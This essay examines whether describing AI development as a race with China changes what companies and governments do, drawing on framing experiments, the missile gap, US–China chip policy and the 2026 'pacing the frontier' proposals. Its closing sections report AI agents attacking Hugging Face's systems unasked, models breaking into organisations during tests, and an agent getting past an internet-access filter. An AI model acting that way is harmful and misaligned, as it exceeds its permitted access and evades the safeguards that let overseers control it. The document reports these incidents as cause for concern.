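Laboratory experiments can show whether expectations change behavior in this way, because the experimenter sets the payoffs. The economist Johanna Mollerstrom reports that in Bohnet and Cooter (2001), small penalties had little effect in a many-player prisoner's dilemma but a large effect in a coordination game. A natural explanation, she writes, is that the penalties changed what people expected of one another, which matters only in a coordination game.

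Other experimenters have changed only the name of a game. Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had 48 male college students play seven rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, called the "Wall Street Game" for some and the "Community Game" for others. Cooperation was 34.6 percentage points higher in the Community Game, according to a survey of such experiments in *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023). Peers had picked the students based on how likely they seemed to cooperate, but these reputations did not predict their choices in the game.

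Liberman and colleagues repeated the experiment with 40 Israeli pilot trainees, using the names "Bursa Game", after the stock exchange, and "Kommuna Game". The trainees cooperated more in the Kommuna Game and expected more cooperation from others. Their flight instructors, who only made predictions, expected no such difference. American students who had not played also failed to foresee how much the name would matter. Being confident that "race" is only a word may therefore be poor evidence that the word has no effect.

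In *Social framing effects* (2012), Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues tried to find out why the name matters. They recruited 448 first-year students in Stockholm, and those in the basic version played once with an anonymous partner in another room. If both cooperated, each earned 50 Swedish kronor (about $6.70 at the time). If neither did, each earned 20. If only one cooperated, that student earned 5 and the other earned 80. When the experimenters called this the "Stock Market Game", 26.4% of students cooperated, compared with 44.9% when they called it the "Community Game".

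If students cared only about money, this game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and their expectations wouldn't affect their choices. But people also care about other things. Suppose a student dislikes taking advantage of a cooperative partner as much as losing 40 kronor. The 80 kronor she would get by doing so is then worth only 40 to her, less than the 50 she gets from mutual cooperation. That makes it an assurance game for her, and she will cooperate if she thinks her partner is more than 60% likely to cooperate. A friendlier name for the game could raise her estimate above 60% without making her any kinder.

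Ellingsen and colleagues tested this against the idea that the word "community" makes people more generous. In one version, a computer chose for the partner, who still received money, and it cooperated as often as real partners had under the same name. The effect of the name disappeared, with 26.8% of students cooperating in the Stock Market Game and 28.7% in the Community Game. It didn't return in a later experiment with 137 students, in which the passive partner could see the game and the student's choice, so a wish to look good probably doesn't explain the original effect.

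In the last version, one student moved first and the other saw the move before choosing, so the second student no longer had to guess. A first student who wanted to cooperate could hope that a like-minded partner would cooperate too. The name again had no effect, although it should have raised cooperation here as well if it made people more generous. Ellingsen and colleagues conclude that names affect people's beliefs rather than their preferences.

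The evidence for this is good but indirect. The researchers didn't ask the students what they expected, and they compared simultaneous games with turn-based ones across separate experiments. The computer also complicates the explanation, because it cooperated as often as people did. If students cared only about what their partner would do, the game's name should have affected them just as much when they played with the computer. Mollerstrom favours a model in which some people want to help a partner they believe to be well-meaning, and students can't infer a partner's intentions from a computer's cooperation.

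Experiments on other kinds of wording also suggest that framing works through beliefs about what the other player will do. Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz described choices as giving or as taking in *Framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game*. The wording changed both behaviour and beliefs in the prisoner's dilemma but had no effect in the dictator game. In the dictator game, one person divides money and the other can only accept, so the person dividing it doesn't have to guess what the other will do.

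### Replications and reversals

The effect of a name is less reliable than the early results suggested. In *Playing a different game*, Columbus, Münich and Gerpott compared "community" with "stock exchange" and also found more cooperation under the friendlier name. They propose that a name affects how much people see their interests as opposed, which is close to what critics say about the word "race". De Haan and Van Veldhuizen (2015) compared "community" with "banker" and found slightly less cooperation under "community". The table shows the 2023 survey's figures for two-player games.

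| Experiment | Players | Rounds | Extra cooperation under the "community" name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liberman and colleagues | 48 | 7 | 34.6 points |
| Ellingsen and colleagues | 448 | 1 | 18.5 points |
| Columbus and colleagues | 204 | 1 | 10.7 points |
| De Haan and Van Veldhuizen | 52 | 1 | −8.9 points |

The smallest experiment found the largest effect, which often happens when a striking early result is partly luck. Ellingsen and colleagues' 18.5 points is the best single estimate because their sample was much larger. The survey also lists five group experiments, in which several people contribute to a shared pot, and none found a clear difference.

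Sometimes a friendly name has the wrong associations. Mollerstrom mentions a study by Dufwenberg and colleagues in which the "community" name did not help, apparently because the participants had a low opinion of their own community. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) reports that people contributed significantly more in a "Wall Street" game than in a "Community" game, but the difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for players' beliefs about one another. A name can therefore work through beliefs and still have the opposite of its intended effect. Officials might likewise disagree about whether "race" means a contest to win or a dangerous waste of money.

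Even without the name, people may supply a frame themselves. *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects* concludes that players of a neutrally described game may bring their own associations, with effects about as large as those of a label. Officials who have spent their careers on missiles may think of an arms race even if nobody uses the phrase.

The 2023 survey includes a new experiment, run in Zurich with 188 people. They played a game in groups of four. The game was called "Community", "Wall Street" or "Environment", or had no special name. Each player received 20 points and could put any number into a shared pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the group. In a single round, the name made no difference. People contributed 11.2 points on average in the Community version and 11.5 in the Wall Street version.

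The players then went through ten more rounds, in new groups each time, and saw the results after every round. Contributions started at similar levels in both versions, but fell from 10.5 points to 4.6 in the Wall Street version. The average over all ten rounds was 11.2 in the Community version and 7.4 in the Wall Street version. Players whom an earlier test had classed as considerate accounted for most of the difference. They kept contributing in the Community version, but many of them gradually stopped in the Wall Street version.

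This may be closer to AI development, in which the same companies repeatedly watch one another's releases. The Wall Street name didn't make people selfish at the start, but their cooperation declined faster. But each version had only two sessions, and the experimenters reshuffled the groups within each session. A few uncooperative choices early on could have influenced everyone in a session, so the 188 players provided fewer than 188 independent observations.

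### From students to states

Experiments with students playing for small sums show that a game's name can change how much they cooperate, even when the payoffs stay the same. They can't show how much a name would change the conduct of a company or a government. A government has far more at stake, consults many people before it acts, and can take months to decide. A policy's name might therefore have less effect, because officials treat it as trivial, or more, because repeated meetings about winning keep them from proposing anything else.

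The students also knew almost nothing about their partners, so they had good reason to take the name as a clue, particularly as both players saw the same name and knew it came from a neutral experimenter. A Chinese official who hears an American describe a race has other information, including budgets, chip orders, intelligence reports and decades of dealings with Washington. He also knows that the American chose the word for a purpose. All this should weaken the effect of a single word, although people who talk of a race also make claims that a name doesn't convey, such as that China will never stop.

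The reasons for cooperating differ too. The students who wanted to cooperate seem to have cared about treating a well-meaning partner fairly. In the models of AI development, a country holds back because it fears a catastrophe, and it would do so just as readily if its rival had stopped out of incompetence. The experiments are therefore better evidence that expectations matter in an assurance game than that AI development is an assurance game.

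At the rates observed in Stockholm, two randomly paired students would both cooperate about 20% of the time in the Community Game, nearly triple the rate of about 7% in the Stock Market Game. If avoiding a race requires both Washington and Beijing to hold back, a change of vocabulary that worked as well as it did on those students would still usually fail, so it would not be a substitute for an agreement.

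The version in which the second student could see her partner's move may be the most useful for judging AI. In that version, the game's name no longer mattered. States can see some of what their rivals do, such as building large data centres and publishing models, but not what the data centres are for or what the rival plans next year. On this evidence, race talk should influence judgements about a rival's purposes most, and judgements about things a government can count least.

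## Whether American race talk changed what Washington and Beijing did

The closest earlier test of race talk is the *missile gap*, the American belief between 1957 and 1961 that the Soviet Union had, or would soon have, far more long-range nuclear missiles than the United States. Historians have since read enough of both governments' records to know roughly what each believed and built, which is not yet possible for AI.

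### The missile gap

The belief started from real events. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile, and in October it used a similar rocket to launch Sputnik, the first satellite. In 1958 the columnist Joseph Alsop forecast that by 1961 the Soviet Union would have 1,000 such missiles and the United States 70. Senator John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. President Eisenhower doubted the gap, partly because American spy planes had found so little, but he didn't want to reveal what they had photographed. By September 1961, satellite pictures had persuaded the intelligence agencies that the Soviet Union had at most 25 launchers. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that it actually had four missiles.

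By 1967 the United States had 1,054 land-based missiles and another 656 on submarines. The false alarm about a missile gap can't explain all of them. Eisenhower had started the two main programmes, Minuteman and Polaris, before Kennedy ran for president. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters within weeks of taking office that there was no gap, but the build-up continued. In *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), the strategic scholar Desmond Ball traced the final numbers largely to bargaining among the White House, the armed forces and Congress. By one account, Kennedy asked McNamara why he wanted 950 Minuteman missiles if 450 would do, and McNamara replied that 950 was the smallest number he could take to Congress "without getting murdered". Years of talk about a gap had made smaller numbers look weak, even to people who no longer believed the gap existed.

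Historians disagree about the effect on Soviet plans. McNamara argued in a 1967 speech that the United States would have built fewer missiles if it had known the truth, and that the Soviet build-up then under way was partly a reaction to the American one. Around 1970 the Soviet land-based force overtook America's. Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist, objected in the 1970s that American spending on strategic weapons had fallen during much of the period when Soviet forces grew. Other accounts stress causes inside the Soviet Union, such as rivalry among missile designers and the armed forces' stronger position after Khrushchev fell in 1964. Historians agree more widely that the imbalance helped persuade Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba in 1962.

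Khrushchev knew how many missiles he had, so all he learned from American speeches about a Soviet lead was that his bluff was working. The false belief in that lead threatened Moscow mainly because it helped justify building more American missiles. Moscow found it more alarming when McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, ended the bluff in October 1961 by accurately announcing that the United States was far ahead.

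The missile gap meets the first of Merton's conditions, because the belief was false, and partly meets the second, because the belief led the United States to build more. But the American response produced a large American lead, the opposite of what the alarmists had described. The vaguer belief that the two countries were in an arms race may have eventually come true.

### Washington from 2017 to 2022

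American alarm about Chinese AI also began with a real event, the Chinese government's AI plan of July 2017, and that plan was itself partly a reaction. Kai-Fu Lee, a Chinese technology investor, wrote in *AI Superpowers* (2018) that China's "Sputnik moment" came two months before the plan, when AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the country's best Go player. On his account, a demonstration of the technology roused China, and speeches had little to do with it.

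Washington reacted quickly to the plan. Transformer cites a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, by the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS, that described a technological contest at least as consequential as the space race. That same year, Altman went much further than the plan, claiming that China had an "AGI Manhattan Project". No evidence of such a project has surfaced since. The officials who heard the claim did little in response, and the government didn't give OpenAI the billions he wanted, though Microsoft put in the first billion in 2019.

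Washington was also turning against China for reasons that had little to do with AI. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) recounts that the Trump administration's 2017 security strategy was the first to treat China's economic rise as an immediate military threat. Tariffs followed, then a law barring federal agencies from buying equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE. This wider quarrel would probably have produced some restrictions on technology anyway, but a history that begins with AI companies and ends with chip controls can easily leave it out.

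American policy matched the talk of a race more closely from 2021. That year the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created and Eric Schmidt chaired, reported that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It asked for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and for tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. The Pentagon's budget request for AI grew from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, well short of fivefold. The government went much further on chips, and in October 2022 it restricted China's access to advanced chips, the equipment for making them and related technical support.

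The best evidence that the commission's view of China influenced those controls is that some of the same people were involved. A WIRED report that Transformer cites traces the controls to a few officials who had overlapped at a Georgetown University think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and at the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had also worked at the commission and had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford. Three weeks before the controls, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in a speech that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible in technologies such as advanced chips. The speech shows what the government believed when it acted, but it can't have caused the policy it announced, because Sullivan's colleagues were already drafting it.

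It is less clear that the belief was about AGI. The Commerce Department justified the controls by pointing to Chinese weapons and surveillance, and ChatGPT came out the following month. Transformer says that fear of AGI partly drove the Biden administration's chip policy, but that key officials became increasingly concerned about AGI only after ChatGPT. The race to AGI therefore explains the further restrictions of 2023 and 2024 better than it explains the first ones. By January 2025, Axios was reporting that Biden's senior officials had calculated every move to keep China from "beating us to the AI punch".

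### Who used the story, and for what

*When the Chips are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, is a historical study of how the technology industry used the story of a race with China to promote policies including export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. The evidence in the Transformer article that draws on it consists of what companies said in advertisements, white papers and hearings, what they asked for, and which of their allies took government jobs.

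The study's most useful finding is that two groups told the race story and drew opposite policy conclusions from it. Under Biden, the influential voices included Schmidt, the Georgetown centre, RAND and Anthropic, and the result was an effort to deny China chips. Under Trump, they have included the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Peter Thiel, and the result has been deregulation and an effort to sell American technology as widely as possible. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser until March 2026, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". Sriram Krishnan, another adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction".

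If a belief in a race can justify both withholding chips and selling them, it can't by itself explain either policy. It may instead affect what people have to promise when they propose a policy. OpenAI's submission on the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every policy proposal. According to Phenomenal World, when the administration asked for such submissions in March 2025, no major technology company dared to suggest selling China leading American hardware. Within months, Nvidia had persuaded the president to resume some sales.

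Tracing can show that a company invoked China and later got what it wanted, but not that the first caused the second. In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, but his stated objection was that it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky ways.

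Sacks gave an even clearer example when he cited a Chinese model in support of a decision Republicans had already made. He said that DeepSeek's R1, which rivalled American models at a much lower cost, showed Trump was right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI. But the Republican platform had promised to revoke the order six months before R1's release, and Trump did so on the day R1 came out.

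Some of the study's findings also deserve more trust than a critic's usual complaint about lobbyists. Transformer discloses that its main funder, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded the Georgetown centre and RAND. Its account of the Biden years therefore criticises its own funder's influence, and Transformer had no obvious reason to invent that influence.

### The same words under two presidents

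Race talk has varied much less than policy. Abiri quotes President Biden's farewell address, which said that "America — not China — must lead the world" in AI and also warned about the dangers of having no safeguards. At a Senate hearing four months later, the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China in the AI race, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". Biden's executive order had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. A government could thus describe a race and still keep some safeguards, and policy changed under a new president, whose party disliked regulation in general.

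In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made the boldest official proposal, advising Congress to set up a Manhattan-style programme for AGI, but Congress has not done so. A year later Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which he compared in his order to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to use AI for scientific research. Rendall and colleagues add that the secrecy and controls typical of the nuclear arms race are still missing, and that the U.S. has repeatedly loosened its chip rules, which a consistently racing government would not do.

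The AI Action Plan of July 2025 is a stronger case. *Against racing to AGI* notes that the plan called it "imperative" for the United States and its allies to win the race. The plan proposed to remove regulatory barriers, speed up the building of data centres and discourage state laws on AI. If its stated reason was the real one, belief in a race changed what Washington did. But the administration was close to the technology industry and had other reasons to want nearly everything in the plan. The China argument probably gave it a way to win over people who didn't care about the industry's profits.

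### The order that Trump postponed

A decision in May 2026 is easier to examine, because the president explained it at the time. On 21 May Trump was due to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity. It would have created a voluntary scheme in which developers could let national security agencies test their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. About three hours before the ceremony, the White House called off the signing. Trump said he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead, adding "we're leading China, we're leading everybody". Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) also gave the lead over China as the reason.

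The reports that Trump cited rivalry with China are therefore correct, but his decision has other explanations. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) recount in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that Sacks rang the president that morning. He reportedly passed on a fear that voluntary review would harden into a licensing system, slow American companies and give China the lead. One source said that Trump "just hates regulation". Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who both run companies that develop advanced models, made similar calls. Sacks also worried that a future administration would make the review compulsory, a concern about the US government that he could have had even if China had no AI industry.

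The order would have slowed companies very little. The leaked draft ruled out any mandatory licence, and much of it dealt with protecting the government's own computers. Frazier and Rozenshtein concede that 90 days is a real burden on a company that takes part, but participation was voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured the scheme, although both had been warning about China for years. Kahn also cites a poll in which 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test AI models before release. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, published the poll. So a mild and apparently popular measure was defeated amid an appeal to China, which may or may not have been decisive.

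But the White House released a version of the order on 2 June. This is the best recorded case of race talk accompanying an American decision on AI safety. At most, it shows that such talk helped delay a voluntary scheme by twelve days.

### What China appears to want

The talk can only have created a race between states if China changed too. The Chinese government's published plans give little sign that it is trying to reach AGI first. In August 2025, a month after the US declared a race for "global dominance" in its own plan, China issued its AI+ plan, which Transformer calls the country's most comprehensive AI blueprint. The plan is about spreading AI through industry, much as an earlier plan did for the internet, and its main concerns are the economy and an ageing population. It doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. China's top planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and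 electricity.

The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions AGI, but commits the country only to exploring its "development paths". The usual Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", so such phrases are hard to interpret. The Communist Party's Politburo had already called for attention to the development of AGI and its risks in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release and more than a year before Aschenbrenner's essay. The party had therefore at least noticed the subject before the loudest American warnings.

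Beijing has also made no concerted move to centralise control of the country's computing power, which Transformer considers necessary for a serious state-led attempt at AGI. This is good evidence against a Chinese Manhattan Project, but weaker evidence against a race. American companies are racing to AGI even though Washington hasn't centralised computing power either, and Chinese companies could do the same.

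The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a step towards superintelligence. But DeepSeek adopted the goal at its founding in 2023, before the American essays and the commission's report of 2024. Chinese founders may well have taken the goal from American companies, which had been announcing it for years, but that would not mean they were acting out of fear of a rival.

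Chinese companies plan to spend much less on AI than American ones. According to Brookings, an American think tank, Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. On average, each of the four planned to spend about nine times Alibaba's annual figure. Phenomenal World reports that President Xi Jinping has tried to slow investment because officials feared a glut and many new data centres were partly idle. A leader who believed that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the world would be unlikely to worry about spare capacity.

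Low spending can also reflect a lack of means. Brookings attributes Chinese laboratories' shortage of computing power to American export controls and limited capital. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that with fewer advanced chips and less money, it wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories to put all their resources into scale. Defenders of the race frame can accept this and argue that China would race if it could, and that its apparent restraint shows only that the export controls are working. The Hudson Institute, a hawkish American think tank, thinks computing power will probably decide the contest and describes a Chinese government "willing and able to mobilize resources" behind strategic technologies.

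China's results are better than its spending suggests. Its best models have trailed America's by about seven months, according to Epoch AI, and its developers release some of the strongest open models. Amadori and colleagues point to further signs that Beijing regards AI as strategic, including a Bank of China announcement of one trillion yuan for the industry and a Reuters report that the government had told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. All of this fits a country that wants a strong AI industry and expects American hostility, but it also fits the early stages of a race to AGI, so the documents and the spending matter more as evidence. Neither can rule out a secret programme, which would leave few public traces.

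### Words and chip controls

Chinese officials have reacted to the United States, but they usually face its rhetoric and its export controls at the same time. Looking at times when the two conflicted can partly separate their effects.

| Date | American words | American chip controls | What China did next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | Promise to keep the largest possible lead | Tightened sharply | Developers got more out of weaker chips |
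| 15 July 2025 | Talk of getting Chinese developers "addicted" | Loosened the day before | Regulators discouraged purchases of the chip now on sale |
| 23 July 2025 | Action Plan declares a race for dominance | Not tightened | AI+ plan in August omitted AGI |

For the period after 2022, controls explain more than words. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) links the restrictions to higher costs and greater uncertainty for Chinese developers, who responded with models that needed less computing power. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, a chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market to comply with the American rules. A developer who can't buy the best chip has to economise, whatever politicians are saying. (Even here the evidence is messy. A committee of the House of Representatives concluded that DeepSeek had also bought restricted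 chips through intermediaries in Singapore.)

The second case comes closest to testing the effect of words alone. On 14 July 2025 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to resume selling its H20 chip in China, and the next day the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, made his televised remark about addiction. *China scrutiny of Nvidia chips sparked by 'insulting' remarks from US official* (2025) relays a Financial Times report that three Chinese agencies then began dissuading companies from buying the H20 because Beijing found his comments insulting. In China, talk of foreign powers and addiction recalls the opium trade. A few weeks later, according to Phenomenal World, the internet regulator banned purchases of Nvidia chips altogether. Washington had just relaxed its controls, so a new US restriction can't explain the change.

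Beijing had other possible reasons to discourage purchases of the H20. Fortune (2025) reported that China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July to explain whether anyone could track the chip or switch it off remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had such "backdoors", but a government that suspected them would have wanted companies to avoid the H20 even without Lutnick's remark. Tom's Hardware's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders* notes that China had been trying to replace foreign chips for several years and that the remark only intensified the effort. Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips* also covered the story, but all these accounts of the insult go back to one newspaper report with unnamed sources.

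Even if the report is right, the effect of Lutnick's words fits badly with a race to AGI. Chinese laboratories are short of computing power, so a government racing to AGI would have ignored the insult and bought the chips. Beijing instead gave up some speed now to depend less on America later, as one would expect from a state worried about a long economic and military rivalry. China had been worried about that since well before anyone mentioned addiction. Lutnick's words were also less about a race than about an intention to make China dependent, which a sensible government would resist in any contest.

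The Action Plan's announcement of a race for dominance had even less effect on China. Phenomenal World describes China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization as a response to the plan, but Chinese leaders announced it only three days after the plan appeared, so they must have prepared it earlier. It also resembles China's older programmes for building infrastructure abroad. China's AI+ plan still emphasised industry, although officials had probably written most of it before July too. Rendall and colleagues cite as a contrary sign an October 2025 NBC News report that China was "starting to talk about AI superintelligence". In September 2026 Beijing agreed to a dialogue on AI with Washington.

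Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American technology controls and China's responses each provoke the other. It also reports that a sense of zero-sum competition now pervades Beijing as well as Washington. This is a serious problem for Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that American-linked people built almost the whole narrative, at least as it applies to the milder belief that the two countries are technological rivals. But if the controls drive this cycle, race talk may have affected China mostly indirectly, by helping to persuade Washington to adopt them. Talk of a missile gap affected the Soviet Union in much the same way, through the weapons the Americans built rather than through Khrushchev reading about the gap in American newspapers.

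### How the three conditions fare

The first condition is that the belief was not already true. The strong claim, that China was racing America to AGI, probably meets it. The Chinese record from 2017 shows an ambition to lead in AI but no visible AGI project, so Altman's version of the claim was false or at best a guess. The same was probably still true in 2024, when the commission recommended its crash programme. The milder claim, that the two countries were competing in AI, does not meet the condition, because China's own plan had already announced that competition.

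Belief in a race with China changed policy somewhat in Washington, but no Chinese policy towards AGI can yet be traced to American talk. Officials who believed in a contest with China wrote the chip controls, and the belief gave them a reason to target computing power in particular. The evidence that it affected domestic regulation is weaker, because the people who invoked China usually had other reasons to oppose rules and had sometimes already decided. The strongest evidence of an effect in Beijing is the reaction to Lutnick, but that reaction did not concern AGI and has at least two other explanations.

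The third condition, that the changed conduct made the belief true, is not met for a race to AGI between the two states, but it is partly met for a contest over chips. American controls gave China a stronger reason to make its own chips, and each Chinese advance then gave American officials a reason to tighten or redesign the controls. But China had been paying to build up a chip industry since at least 2014, so the controls intensified an existing effort.

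If China pooled its computing power for AGI, or bought every foreign chip it could get regardless of insults, that would be much better evidence of a state race than another speech from Washington or Beijing. Critics would still need some record of why Beijing made the decision to show that American talk had caused it, and governments seldom publish such records until long afterwards.

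## What changes when developers and governments stop speaking of a race

Critics of the race frame have proposed several replacements. Adopting one could change what each side expects its rivals to do, or how good or bad each side thinks winning and losing would be. It could also change only the wording, with no effect on either.

CNAS (2025) urged the United States to stop running a 100-metre dash and act like a "strategic marathoner". This changed little more than the wording, since a marathon is also a race and CNAS still wanted America to gain a lasting advantage. But even this small change could affect a decision. A short delay that would lose a sprint hardly matters in a marathon, so an official who believes in the marathon should find a six-month pause less alarming.

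### Sharing the benefits

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh sketched two alternatives that go further than making the race longer. An online post from 2018, *Shaping economic incentives for collaborative AGI*, quotes them at length. The first is "AI for global benefit", which a United Nations agency had promoted at a summit in 2017. The second, "cooperation for safe AI", comes with an argument about costs. Making a self-driving car safe takes data from a wide range of conditions, including accidents and near misses, and this may cost considerably more than developing the technology. Companies that pool the data would all gain.

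If the argument about costs is right, this frame describes a real feature of companies' payoffs that talk of a race hides. The frame probably suits cars better than frontier AI. A carmaker gives away little by publishing its near misses, but a laboratory that explains how it trained its best model may give away its lead. One commenter on the post suggested that AI researchers collaborate on safety and keep their capabilities work to themselves.

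The post's author didn't expect describing AI development in friendlier terms to be enough. Employers who must pay for accidents develop a culture of safety, and that culture can outlast the rule that produced it. The author therefore wanted governments to reward collaboration now, so that it would already be a habit when someone built AGI. A commenter preferred guidelines that researchers adopt voluntarily and governments later turn into law. The author replied that voluntary arrangements work only if everyone has an incentive to follow them, and that in an arms race not everyone does.

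A promise to share the gains would change the incentives directly. The post quotes Nick Bostrom as saying that developers who expect to share fully in the benefits, even if they lose, have less reason to put speed before safety. RAND's model gives an idea of how much sharing this requires. In the earlier example, with 100 for coming first, 20 for coming second and a shared cost of 10, both countries race because accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, which is worth 16. If second place were worth more than 50, that increase would be worth less than the cost of 10, and a country that expected its rival to hold back would prefer to hold back too. If the loser's share has to come out of the winner's, the threshold is a split of 85 to 35.

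However, the loser has to believe the promise, and a company's mission statement isn't a contract. In slides for a talk, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Ó hÉigeartaigh lists a global agreement on the benefits of AGI among the topics to work out, and asks what would be "good enough". Werner describes how the laboratories, meanwhile, went from speaking of shared benefit to speaking of a contest that one side must win.

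### The race to the top

Anthropic kept the word "race" but changed what the competitors are supposed to compete for. In a *race to the top*, companies try to outdo one another on safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says this means showing that responsible practices are possible and using market-like forces to spread them, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

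His example is recruitment. Many people who join Anthropic do so because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. This changes payoffs, because a rival that ignores the practice loses engineers. Nobody has to trust anybody for it to work. (The only account of how well it works comes from Amodei, who also says that people underestimate it.)

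The method should work best for practices that require little sacrifice. A company may be willing to publish a risk assessment to attract a few good engineers, but it probably wouldn't give up six months of a lead for them. Amodei also admits that leading gives a company more power to improve others' practices but speeds up the whole field.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic is wrong to race to superintelligence in order to lead a "race to the top" on safety, because this encourages its rivals to join both races. He thinks the second race would make up for the first only if the "top" were safe enough, and that Anthropic's standards are still far too low. He also notes that Amodei concedes the method works to some extent from second place, which weakens the case for being first. A defender of Anthropic could answer that a safety-minded company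 in tenth place would attract nobody. That seems right, but it only supports staying near the front.

### Pacing

In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI workers from nearly a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. EMARKETER's *Americans doubt US AI leadership as China gains an edge in perception* describes it as a petition urging the United States to support international tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

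On 12 September, Amodei (2026) took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its next generation. He was also alarmed by an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

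By *pacing* he meant improving AI slowly enough for safety work to keep up, without halting training altogether. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, the kind of access an employee has.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
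3. Democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can check compliance.

The first step mainly affects beliefs. A rival will doubt a bare promise to hold back, but it has less reason to doubt an outsider who has watched the training. The second step could change payoffs if it included a penalty for companies that broke the limits.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry police itself. Amodei compares his evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a newsletter about the article, that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can punish the bank. Without penalties, evaluators can report that a company is racing but can't make racing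 less attractive. They could still help in an assurance game by showing each player that the others are holding back.

Someone who speaks of pacing and says "we would slow down if they did" also acknowledges that the rival might hold back, a possibility that "they will build it anyway" rules out. He reveals that he prefers joint restraint to winning alone. If he is sincere, his rivals learn that he is playing an assurance game, which they could not have learned from speeches about winning.

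Amodei's language about China changed much less, though. In the second essay he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he wants to keep export controls while seeking cooperation on safety. So he wants to slow one race while staying ahead in another. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but says Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard also sees a contradiction in assuming that the United States would still control AI that had become powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances.

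### How the others replied

The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already proposed an industry body to test frontier models. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) reports that other AI leaders had endorsed the proposal.

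Three days after Amodei's essay, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. A month earlier, he had called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote. Trump rejected the idea of slowing down together outright. Axios reported that he considered a strong and smart president the only guardrail AI needed. Rendall and colleagues take his line "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" from a New York Times report published two days after the essay.

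A clean test of whether race language affects behavior would need similar companies that differed only in how they talked. In 2026 the language changed in some places and not in others, but everybody was reacting to the same alarming incidents, so the two influences are hard to separate. Still, the timing of the year's pauses and the stated reasons for them are some evidence of what caused them.

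| Announced or reported | What stopped or slipped | What came before it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 August | OpenAI: some training of its latest models, for two weeks | The attack on Hugging Face |
| 31 August | Anthropic: outside cyber evaluations and some higher-risk training, for several weeks | Its models had broken into three organisations during tests |
| By 25 September | OpenAI: other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | An agent got past a filter on its internet access |
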